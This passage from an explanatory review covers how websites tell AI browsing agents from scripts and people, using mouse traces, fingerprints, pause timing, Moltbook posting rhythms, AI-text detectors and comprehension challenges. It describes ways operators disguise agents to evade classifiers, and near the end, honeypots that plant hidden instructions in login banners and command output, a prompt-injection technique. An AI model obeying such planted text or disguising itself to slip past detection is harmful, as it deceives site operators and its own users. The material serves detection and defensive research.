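The simulated bots are a more serious problem for separating agents from scripts. The paper argues that its detection of agents doesn't depend on how realistic the bots are, because the agent and human data are both real. This is true of how many agents the classifiers catch and how well they separate agents from people, but the real data reveal little about how many scripts the classifiers would wrongly label as agents. The simulated bots with simple mouse movement held the button down for about 50 milliseconds on average, and their pointers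 jumped before roughly half of their clicks. Real scripts that use Playwright's ordinary click command would produce the same near-instant clicks as Claude did, because the same library performs them. If the signal is an artifact of the library, as the researchers say, their classifier would probably label many such scripts as agents.

Comparing two studies also suggests that an agent's traces depend on the tool it uses. In Wang and Vekaria's experiment, Claude for Chrome normally filled in text fields without pressing a key. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, a Claude model that worked from screenshots through Anthropic's computer-use tool moved the pointer from one click to the next and typed text character by character. Gemini and ChatGPT agents that worked from screenshots did the same, and all three produced roughly 40 to 70 key presses per session. Skyvern and AutoGen, which used Playwright,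 produced almost none. The Claude models in the two studies may also have been different versions, but the difference in tools is the simpler explanation.

That study reports 100% accuracy in separating six agents and 30 people by behavior, but the test site may have contributed to this result. Four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their trials, apparently because they had listed the pages in advance and dropped the final one. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened, so it could have used this habit, which might not appear on another site. The behavioral test also didn't include scripted bots. The study's three crawlers, which are programs that follow links and download pages, don't run a page's JavaScript, so they left no record of mouse or keyboard activity. The missing record makes a simple crawler easy to tell from an agent that uses a browser,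 but it doesn't help with scripted bots that also use a browser.

### Scripts and agents in the same shop

*Proof-of-Agentness* provides the most direct comparison because it tested scripts and agents on the same shopping site. Its 720 visits included 72 by twelve people, 432 by six scripted bots and 216 by three agents. The agents were Browser Use, a model connected to the browser-control library Playwright, and OpenAI's Codex working from screenshots. Two of the bots were ordinary scripts, one written with Playwright and the other with Selenium, a similar library. Two others posed as agents by using Browser Use and the second agent's Playwright connection, and one posed as a person by sending input through the operating system. The sixth bot only downloaded pages, so the classification excluded it.

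Forty features represented each visit, covering browser attributes, counts of requests and clicks, pointer and keyboard input, the order of events and timing. The visitors had three shopping tasks: buying two specified Wi-Fi adapters, choosing a USB drive, and choosing two different wireless mice within a budget. Each classifier was trained on two tasks and tested on the third. The test included four people whose visits were not in its training data. The results for the 600 test visits follow.

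| Classifier | Bots labelled bots | Bots labelled agents | Agents labelled agents | Agents labelled bots | People labelled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 313 | 47 | 216 | 0 | 24 |
| Support vector machine | 314 | 46 | 216 | 0 | 24 |
| XGBoost | 360 | 0 | 209 | 7 | 24 |
| Random forest | 360 | 0 | 216 | 0 | 24 |

Every classifier separated people from bots and agents without error, so all the mistakes were between bots and agents. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, caught every agent but also labelled 47 of 360 bot visits as agents, a false-positive rate of 13% among bots. Of the visits it labelled as agents, 82% were agents. Agents made up more than a third of the test visits, so that percentage would be much lower on a site where bots greatly outnumber agents.

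All 47 errors came from the task with the wireless mice, where the classifier mislabelled 39% of the 120 bot visits. It mislabelled none in the other two tasks. An average over tasks can hide the fact that a detector fails badly on one kind of page. Wang and Vekaria's classifier also failed badly when it was first tested on flight booking.

The random forest made no errors, but the 360 bot visits came from only five programs, with 72 visits each. The classifier had been trained on all five programs, and on all three agents, doing the other two tasks. The result shows that these five scripts behaved differently from these three agents, and that the difference carried over to a new shopping task. The test did not measure how often the random forest would mislabel a script it had not been trained on.

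Still, the experiment suggests that page traces contain more than execution artifacts. The two scripts that posed as agents used the same tools as real agents, so the tools alone can hardly explain how the random forest told them apart. Adding counts of requests, clicks, text inputs and scrolls to the browser attributes improved the classifiers most, raising the average F1 by 16 to 24 percentage points. Timing later added another 6 to 8 points. An agent that opens a product page, goes back and tries another makes a different number of clicks from a script that goes directly to the right product. These differences reflect how the visitor chose its steps, but a programmer could remove many of them by adding detours and delays to a script. The researchers call timing an unreliable indicator because it is easy to alter.

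Network fingerprints did not help separate these visitors. All three agents and some of the bots opened encrypted connections the same way ordinary Chrome does. The two scripts that posed as agents also formatted their requests the same way as the agents whose tools they used.

### What one page visit gives away

A site may want to classify a visitor before it has much behavior to observe. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how well it can do this with the network address, network fingerprint and browser attributes from a single page visit. They sent six agents, three browser-automation libraries and three simple download tools to a set of test sites, and visited the sites themselves for comparison. Leaving out the download tools, they trained a random forest to identify the visitor in each of 1,370 visits.

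| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the encrypted connection | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Address and connection | 81% |
| Browser attributes | 93% |
| All of them | 99% |

How easily an agent could be recognized depended heavily on where it ran. Cloud agents run on their providers' computers, which tend to have unusual and stable configurations. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a 1280 × 960 pixel screen and 13 processor cores, the same combination that Wang and Vekaria recorded. Agents on the user's own computer were harder to recognize from their network connections. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, shared connection fingerprints with a person using Chrome on the same machine, and so did scripts that controlled Chrome through Selenium.

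The browser attributes distinguished automation libraries from people and agents. The main sign of Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer was the navigator.webdriver flag. Some agents had settings meant to hide them, but these often made them easier to detect because the altered attributes were inconsistent with each other.

So under default settings, a single visit can sometimes separate a script from an agent, which *Proof-of-Agentness* could not do with network fingerprints alone. But the flag describes how software has configured the browser, not who chooses the clicks, and the Munich researchers left it out of their search for the best features because anyone can easily fake it. An agent whose harness leaves the flag on would look like a script, and a script that turns it off might look like an agent. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' experiment also came from only two Linux computers,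 so the 99% mostly shows that the classifier can recognize a known set of tools on known machines.

### Watching the whole session

Commercial detection has moved toward continuous observation. In July 2026, Cloudflare began offering Precursor to websites on its network. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare inserts a script into a site's pages as they pass through its servers. The script records pointer movement, typing rhythm, changes of focus (which element on the page will receive the next keystroke) and whether the page is visible. To protect privacy, it records when keys are pressed but not which ones. It periodically sends the data to Cloudflare, which updates its estimate of whether the visitor is a bot.

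Unlike a one-time CAPTCHA, the script can compare different signals over a longer period. Cloudflare checks, for instance, whether pointer activity matches the time the page was visible and whether typing occurs only when a text field has the focus. It also checks the shape of pointer movements, because a hand turning at the wrist tends to draw an arc with a slight tremor, while simple automation moves the pointer in a straight line or along a mathematically perfect curve. A program might imitate a person convincingly for one click, but Elmore and Wolters argue that doing so across several pages is much harder. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), the system can also recheck visitors who have passed a challenge if their behavior changes.

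Cloudflare applies this on a far larger scale than any experiment. Lee and Elmore report 206 million evaluations in 24 hours, across more than 73,000 sites and parts of sites. They found that suspicious behavior often begins mid-session, after a login check would have ended. This supports continuous observation, but neither article gives an error rate, so it is unclear how often Precursor is right.

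Precursor also groups agents with other automation. Its stated purpose is to distinguish human traffic from "automated or agentic traffic", which includes both scrapers and shopping agents. Cloudflare's *Precursor*, the product's documentation, likewise describes the target as automation that looks legitimate in individual requests but not over a whole session. An analyst could use such a system to filter out human traffic, but would then have to separate the agents from everything else it flags.

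### Ordinary software that would be flagged

Test automation is the most obvious kind of automation to mistake for an agent. Before releasing a new version of an online shop, developers may run a Playwright or Selenium script that searches for a product, puts it in the basket and goes to the checkout. They may also run it every night. The script's clicks lack pointer movements, as do those of an agent that uses the same library. Monitoring services that log in every few minutes to check that a site works would look similar.

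RPA that runs in a browser would cause the same difficulty. A program that copies invoices into an online accounting system may fill each field in one step and click without moving the pointer. To a detector trained on the Munich data, this would look much more like the Claude sessions than like a person solving a CAPTCHA. Some RPA programs instead send keystrokes and clicks through the operating system, and their traces would look more like a human clerk's.

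Accessibility tools are a different case because the person using them chooses every step. Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, compared recordings of sighted people, blind people and agents doing the same computer tasks. A sighted person points at a button, while someone using a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, may press Tab six times to reach it. Blind and sighted users differed sharply in such details but mostly used the same methods to complete the tasks. A detector that relies on pointer movement could therefore flag a blind shopper as an agent. So could an overly strict check that typing happens only in text fields, because people who navigate by keyboard also press keys elsewhere on the page.

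Other everyday tools leave parts of the same trace. Password managers fill in login forms without keystrokes, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. A classifier that uses many features may still recognize these users as human, since someone who uses a password manager still moves the mouse like a person. But the human data in the main experiments came from undergraduates, CAPTCHA solvers and small groups of volunteers, with no separate results for people who use assistive technology. Site operators who block visitors based on such a classifier would not know how many disabled users they turn away.

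### Agents that would be missed

All the behavioral markers require a page that runs its script in the visitor's browser, but many agents don't load the page in a browser. Fayolle and colleagues excluded ordinary chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini from their experiment because these typically fetched a page with a plain request, as a download tool would. Such a request has no pointer, keyboard or screen to measure.

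Agents can also work through an API, an interface that lets software send instructions directly to a service. *Proof-of-Agentness* lists a growing number of services that offer agents this access through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. They include the payment companies Stripe and PayPal, the shopping platform Shopify and the software-development site GitHub. An agent might find, order and pay for a product without producing any mouse events, and an ordinary program can use the same interfaces.

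Agents that control a whole computer through its operating system are an intermediate case. They use the page, but their input passes through the same channels as a person's, so the Munich researchers expect their own detector to miss them. They may still be recognizable in other ways. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, three of the four classifiers identified every visit by the Codex agent, which worked from screenshots and operated the browser's visible controls. However, those classifiers had trained on the same agent and could use its timing and sequence of actions as well as its mouse events.

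When an agent uses an API, the service can observe only when each request arrived, what the agent requested and any text it included.

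## Reading pauses and activity rhythms

The timing of an actor's requests may provide some evidence of how it chooses its steps, because a language model needs time to respond.

### Why a model leaves pauses

An agent that works from screenshots sends each one to its model and waits for the reply before it acts. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) measured how two agents that operate a computer spend their time. Planning and reflection, which both involve calls to a large model, took 76% to 96% of the time Agent S2 spent on a task. For GTA1, planning and judging took 91% to 96%. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took very little time.

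A website visited by such an agent would therefore record a pause, some activity and another pause. If the model's reply contains several commands, such as filling in three fields and pressing a button, they may arrive in a burst. A simple script already has its next step and can act as soon as the page loads, unless its programmer tells it to wait.

### Calculating the coefficient of variation

An analyst can describe an actor's rhythm by measuring the gaps between consecutive actions. Actions at 0, 12, 13 and 14 seconds have gaps of 12, 1 and 1 seconds. The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Equal gaps have a CoV of 0, and events that occur independently at random have a CoV of about 1.

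Here are three invented series of six gaps each.

| Actor | Gaps (seconds) | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled script | 5, 5, 6, 4, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Agent | 12, 1, 1, 14, 1, 1 | 5 | 5.69 | 1.14 |
| Person | 3, 8, 5, 2, 9, 3 | 5 | 2.65 | 0.53 |

The agent's gaps differ from their mean by 7, −4, −4, 9, −4 and −4. The squares of these differences average 32.3, and the square root of that is 5.69. All three actors are equally fast on average, so only the variation in their gaps distinguishes them.

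The CoV does not reflect the order of the gaps. A person who reads for 12 seconds and then clicks through three pages could produce exactly the same series as the agent. The result also depends on the time scale. If a timer wakes this agent every four hours, its sessions will look regular over a week even though its actions look irregular from second to second.

Experiments disagree on how much timing adds: the Munich study did not need its pause-and-burst features, while timing did improve the classifiers in *Proof-of-Agentness*.

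### Recognizing a model by its tempo

Different models pause differently. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 14 models was driving a browser. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several smaller ones that anyone can download. Each attempted the same 1,050 tasks, drawn from two sets of questions to answer on Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. All used the same harness, Midscene.js, so differences in behavior came mostly from the models.

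The researchers reduced each session to 41 features and trained an XGBoost classifier on them. The paper's headline F1 of 0.96 is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task set, while guessing would score about 0.07. The most informative features were the standard deviation of the gaps, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action.

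The classifier did much worse when conditions changed.

| Trained and tested on | Models | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task set | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| Different task sets on the same site | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Different sites | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| Same harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
| Different harnesses | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Both harnesses pooled, then tested on each | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |

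The second harness was Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. A classifier trained on one harness was about as good as guessing on the other. Training on both restored most of the performance, so the models left recognizable traces in both harnesses, but the traces differed from one harness to the other.

The software that runs the model mattered less. Lugoloobi and colleagues served three models through two programs, vLLM and SGLang, and a classifier trained on one still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other. They did not vary the processor type or server location, either of which could change the pauses.

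An agent's operator can try to disguise it by changing its tempo or browsing procedure, but either disguise works only until the observer has labelled examples to train on. When the researchers inserted random delays between actions, the original classifier's F1 fell sharply. It largely recovered after they retrained the classifier on delayed sessions, because the classifier then relied more on where the agents clicked and which keys they pressed. When they told four models to follow a set browsing procedure, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

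A classifier has no labelled examples of an agent that nobody has catalogued. To simulate this, the researchers left one model out of training and tested whether the classifier rated its sessions as unfamiliar. The score is the probability that a session from the missing model is rated less familiar than one from a model in the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task set. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognize when it was in the training data, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four task sets. When it was left out, the classifier tended to mistake it for one in the training data.

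An observer should therefore treat a match with a known agent as some evidence and the lack of a match as almost none. Short visits make identification even harder. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.56 after 50, and it came close to the full-session result only after about 100.

The experiment also included no people or scripts, because the researchers assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent. The results show that tempo carries information about the model, but not how often a script would have a similar tempo. For an unknown agent, a pattern that follows from the agent's loop may be more useful. A site could compare the pause before a choice among 40 similar products with the pause before pressing "next" on a nearly empty page. An actor that consistently takes longer when there is more to work out is probably doing some processing between steps.

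### Regular posting on Moltbook

A timer may set an agent's rhythm of activity over days. Many accounts on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, run on OpenClaw. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" timer that regularly wakes the agent to work through a checklist. In Moltbook's first days, the site instructed agents to check it every four hours or more.

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and announced the end of humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) asked whether people had prompted these posts. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, and that an owner who told it to post right away would disrupt that pattern. Using 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over 14 days, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between each account's posts, leaving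 out comments because agents often write them in reaction to something.

Only 9,838 accounts, or 18%, had the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% had a CoV above 1.0, which Li classed as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between. Li traced six famous themes to their first appearance and found that three came from irregular accounts and none from a clearly regular one.

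Nobody had labelled which posts people had prompted, so Li looked for independent checks on the classification. Two of them tested whether irregular accounts showed more signs of carrying out an assigned task, such as posting promotional material, and whether their owners' Twitter accounts looked disposable. Neither was significantly associated with posting rhythm, so these two checks did not support the classification. Li concludes that the three signals measure different aspects of human involvement, which may be true.

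Li's main evidence comes from an outage. Moltbook went offline after a security breach and canceled every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that agents under close human control returned first. But elsewhere Li writes that agents running on heartbeats resumed before human operators did, and reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the three days after the restart.

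The outage may also have created some of the irregularity. Li gives its length as 44 hours, although the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Even a 44-hour outage would leave a gap of about 48 hours in the record of an agent that posts exactly every four hours. If the other 19 gaps are all four hours, the agent's CoV is 1.55, which counts as human-influenced under Li's method. Li's listed steps for calculating the CoV don't include removing this gap, so accounts that posted before the outage and returned soon after it would tend to look irregular whether or not anyone had prompted them.

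### What regular and irregular posting can mean

Li's measure is about human steering and does not separate agents from scripts, because a scheduled script is at least as regular as an agent with a heartbeat. The following accounts are invented, and all run without human prompting.

| Account | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Script that posts at 9:00 and 17:00 every day | 0.33 | Autonomous |
| Agent that wakes every four hours and always posts | 0 | Autonomous |
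| Agent that wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | In between |
| Agent that posts every four hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |

For the third account, the CoV is √(1 − p), where p is the probability of posting at each wake-up. An agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to have an expected CoV below 0.5. An agent that posts selectively will therefore look less autonomous than a script that posts the weather twice a day.

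Something like the fourth account did happen. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the site changed the heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on February 5. The change fell within the period Li studied, so some agents may have become irregular by following their instructions.

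Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their 40-day study. Ninety-nine were irregular by the study's own threshold, a CoV of 0.7 or more, yet the accounts were plainly automated. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and about a quarter of all the gaps in the group were shorter than a second. The accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by long idle periods. This analysis shows that software can be very irregular, but it doesn't show that Li misclassified the same accounts, because it covered comments as well as posts.

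The researchers attribute these bursts to batch-processing bots rather than agents that read and think before they post. But an agent could also produce a burst by writing several replies first and then submitting them together. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes an account called eudaemon_0 that posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. No person could type that fast, but the account also answered other agents' arguments in detail and corrected a false claim about itself within six minutes. Lewis accepts that very regular posting can show that an account is automated, but denies that irregular posting shows that its author is human. An agent's posting may be irregular because it starts when someone mentions it, or stops when its owner closes a laptop or runs out of paid model use.

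Comparing the timing of several accounts can be more informative than measuring each one separately. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median time between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one operator ran all four with a script, although their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. Such a pattern is a good reason to treat several accounts as one actor before looking for signs of an agent.

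### Steering an agent in advance

A person can also steer an agent without disturbing its rhythm. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes the text files that control a typical Moltbook agent. SOUL.md defines its personality and beliefs, HEARTBEAT.md contains its instructions for when it wakes, and MEMORY.md stores information between sessions. An owner could write "argue that humans are obsolete" in SOUL.md and leave the agent alone for a month. It would post at regular intervals, and Li's method would class it as autonomous even though the owner chose its message.

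There is some evidence that agents write like their owners. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. The agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Owners may have written these traits into the agents' files, or the agents may have picked them up through everyday use.

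The files do not fully determine how agents behave. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and that the match weakened as they interacted more. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. These findings are compatible with the evidence of transfer, since an owner's influence can be detectable across thousands of pairs and still explain little of what any one agent writes.

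People can also bypass the agent. 10a Labs found that, before Moltbook required a verification test, two accounts probably run by one person flooded the site with identical posts, including 4,999 in a minute. A simple program could have done this through the site's API, without a language model.

### Ordinary causes of the same rhythms

Rate limits can turn steady activity into bursts. If a site allows 20 requests a minute, a fast scraper may send 20 in two seconds and then wait for the next minute. When Moltbook capped new accounts at three posts and 20 comments in their first day, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to four. An analyst should compare any sudden change in rhythm with the site's limits before attributing it to the actor.

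Queues also make office automation run in bursts. An RPA program that enters invoices may process 30 in a row when the morning's email arrives and then sit idle until the afternoon. Scheduled jobs, such as nightly backups and hourly price checks, run at regular intervals, though they may drift by a few minutes when the computer is busy.

A slow server can make any visitor appear to be thinking. If a shop takes eight seconds to deliver a page, a script that waits for the page will leave gaps of at least eight seconds between requests. The site can correct for this by timing each pause from when the page finishes loading. A service that receives only API requests can subtract its own response time, but it can't measure delays on the client's side, such as a slow connection or a failed request that the program is waiting to retry.

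Programmers also add random delays to avoid overloading a site or being detected. A scraper that waits between 0 and 10 seconds, with every length equally likely, has a mean gap of 5 seconds and a CoV of 0.58, close to the invented person's 0.53. Its waits would not depend on the page's content, so comparing its waits on easy and difficult pages might still expose it.

That comparison would work less well on a fixed workflow that uses a language model. A program that sorts customer messages, for example, also waits for its model and may wait longer for a long complaint than for a short question.

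## Testing whether the actor understands language

A fixed workflow that calls a language model pauses for the model's output much as an agent does, so an analyst may learn more from how an actor uses and responds to language than from its pauses. Fluent writing is some evidence that the actor understands language, but acting on the meaning of text it had no reason to expect is stronger evidence.

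Suppose an online form for suppliers' invoices adds an instruction that, for amounts over $500, the reference field must contain the name of the person who approved the purchase. An RPA program keeps entering the invoice number, while a clerk or an agent enters the name. The name shows that someone or something read the instruction and changed an action because of it. A well-written covering letter would be much weaker evidence, because a script could be attaching the same letter, written by a person last year, to every invoice.

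The new sentence is a probe, meaning a deliberate change or request that an observer makes to see how the actor responds.

### Detecting text that a model wrote

Software that detects AI-written text uses only the weaker kind of evidence. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to pick likely words. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing.

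Error rates vary widely among detectors of AI-written text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that period, so nearly every flag was a mistake. One detector flagged almost none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. After professional editors corrected the manuscripts, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, and another's fell from 17% to 8%. Since the writers and content were the same, these detectors must have been reacting partly to style. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much worse non-native writers fare.

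Commercial detectors mistake human writing for AI writing far less often. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages that 99 published authors wrote before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT.

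| Detector | Human-written text | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 0.02% |
| Pangram, GPTZero | 495 passages by published authors | 0% each |
| Originality.ai | The same 495 passages | 4% |
| Binoculars | Manuscripts by non-native speakers | 0.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | The same manuscripts | 25% |
| RADAR | The same manuscripts | 88% |
| Log-rank | The same manuscripts | 100% |

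Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. The rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled a whole essay as AI-written, but also counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

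Detectors also miss a good deal of AI writing. In Epoch AI's test, they caught nearly everything that models wrote from a basic prompt. When a model had five passages by a particular author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its texts, and about a quarter of its scientific texts.

Detectors can also miss text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts, and trained their own detectors, set to flag only 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of the rewrites by Meta's newer Muse-Glimmer. Running 23 detectors together, one for each version, caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. Another detector, Pangram, had almost no false positives but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

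Much of the text entered on a website is also too short to judge. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found the detector Pangram fairly reliable on passages of under 50 words, but GPTZero and OriginalityAI unsuitable for them. Search queries and delivery notes are usually shorter still. Non-native writers may also be most at risk of false positives on short texts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported that its own product had a significant gap in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but gives no measured rate.

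### People who use a model's words

A detector can correctly flag text that a model has edited and still mislead someone who is looking for agents. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test in which a model lightly edited abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. A non-native speaker who asks a chatbot to correct a message before posting it could be flagged too, even though the ideas and the decision to post were their own.

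Others let a chatbot write the whole answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to fill in surveys about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when someone copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted to using AI. This included 8% of people who took the basic survey on the recruitment site Prolific and 84% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

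When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the participants suspected of using a model answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". The researchers could not verify who had used a model, and some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have been clicking at random or running scripts. But they found no sign that anyone had used a browsing agent, so an analyst who treated model-like answers as evidence of agents would probably have been wrong every time.

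### A question with a hidden answer

*Proof-of-Agentness*, whose passive experiment compared scripts and agents in the same shop, also includes an active test in which the service gives each visitor a report and a question about it.

1. The service prepares a private library of 40 report templates with blanks for names and values, 208 names to put in them, and 291 questions. Each question comes with a short function that computes its answer.
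2. For each visitor, a program picks a template at random, fills the blanks and keeps a table of the values it used. It computes the answer from this table, so it never has to interpret the report.
3. The visitor receives the finished report and the question, but not the table.
4. The service compares the visitor's answer with its own.

In one example, the report is 624 words long and describes laboratory tests on six substances. The question is which of two receptors, GABA-A and CXCR4, had the higher IC50 (the concentration of a substance that halves a biological activity). A table in the report lists 0.14 for GABA-A and 8.35 for CXCR4, so the answer is CXCR4. To answer, the visitor has to pick out those two values from dozens of others, including IC50 values for other substances. The report also describes the receptors as practically interchangeable early on and later retracts this.

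The researchers gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two scripts. The models scored between 85% and 100%, and 96.5% overall. One script, which looked for answers near words from the question, scored 21%. The other, which used fixed patterns to extract facts, scored 4%. The models typically took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds per question and used an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each. Creating and checking a challenge took the server about a third of a millisecond.

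One correct answer is only modest evidence, because it is about 4.6 times as probable for one of these models as for the better script (0.965 / 0.21). If a service asks three questions and mistakes are independent, a model gets all three right about 90% of the time and the script about 0.9%, which raises the ratio to nearly 100. But the weakest model would fail this longer test 39% of the time. Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to comprehension. Claude Haiku 5.5 left two questions about food safety unanswered because of a safety filter.

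The two scripts were simple, and a determined programmer could write better ones. Twenty of the questions named two candidates, as in the receptor example, so a script that picked one at random would get half of these right. Someone who collected enough challenges could also work out the templates and write rules for each. The researchers therefore recommend replacing the library periodically.

An even easier option is for a programmer to send the report and question to a language model and submit its reply. An ordinary script can take over after that single call. *Proof-of-Agentness* acknowledges this, and its definition requires only that a model interpret information, select an action or produce a response at some point in the interaction. The test therefore shows that a language model took part, but not that the model chooses the goals or even the next click. The paper also proposes a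 score from 0 to 100 for a service's confidence that a visitor is an agent. A visitor that passes the challenge gets 100, even if the rest of its behavior looks like a script's.

The researchers argue that the cost of calling a model could still discourage mass abuse. But at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, an average answer costs about a sixth of a cent, and a script can spread that cost over every request it makes before the next challenge. More frequent challenges would raise the cost for both scripts and genuine agents.

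A programmer can also prepare for the challenge easily, because although the report is new each time, they know that one will come and where its answer should go. An instruction in an unusual place is harder to plan for.

### A decoy server with hidden instructions

An early experiment used such instructions to look for agents among hackers. Reworr and Volkov (2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*) set up honeypots for the research organization Palisade Research. A honeypot is a decoy server that looks vulnerable, and its owner records what attackers do to it. Automated programs constantly try to log in to such servers.

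The researchers placed messages addressed to language models in the login banner, in some files and in the output of common commands. In one message, they asked the model to enter the meaningless command "cat8193" before continuing its task. In another, they asked it to add the name of the first US president, which an attacker had to supply from general knowledge. They then asked any attacker that complied for a poem about its original purpose, which might reveal its instructions.

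An ordinary bot would ignore these messages, but a curious person might follow them, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so a fast reply could rule out a person but not a bot.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight potential agents. One attacker followed the instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another also followed them but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought this was probably a person playing along.

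*LLM Agent Honeypot*, Palisade Research's public dashboard for the project, later reported 16,629,593 interactions, with data into December 2025. Fourteen of these interactions passed the test with hidden instructions, and three of those also passed the timing test. The 14 came from seven network addresses, two of them nearly identical, so there may have been fewer than seven attackers.

These low counts don't mean that attacks by agents were rare everywhere. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign, discovered by Anthropic in September 2025, in which agents did 80–90% of the work of attacking about 30 organizations. Attackers who choose specific targets have little reason to visit a random decoy. The honeypot would also miss any agent that ignored the hidden instructions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say almost nothing is known about how attacking agents behave,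 and recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on them.

The timing test is also dated. Only two of the eight models in *Proof-of-Agentness* had a median response time under 1.7 seconds. Their task involved more reading than a login banner does, but a limit based on the agents of 2024 would probably now reject many real agents.

### Why hidden instructions work less well now

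An agent's model receives both its user's request and the content of web pages or servers as text. Early models often obeyed instructions wherever they appeared, which let a malicious page take control of them, an attack known as prompt injection. Developers now train models to prioritize their users' instructions over text they encounter while working, and build harnesses that limit what such text can do. These defenses also make a detector's hidden instructions less effective.

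In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had five models attack a decoy server containing a message that asked the attacker to report its model and harness. The wording came from a published attack in the same style that Palisade had used. In 30 runs, no agent gave its true name. In the runs the researchers analyzed further, every agent recognized the message as a prompt injection, and more than half concluded from it that the server was a trap. They continued the attack but warned their operator.

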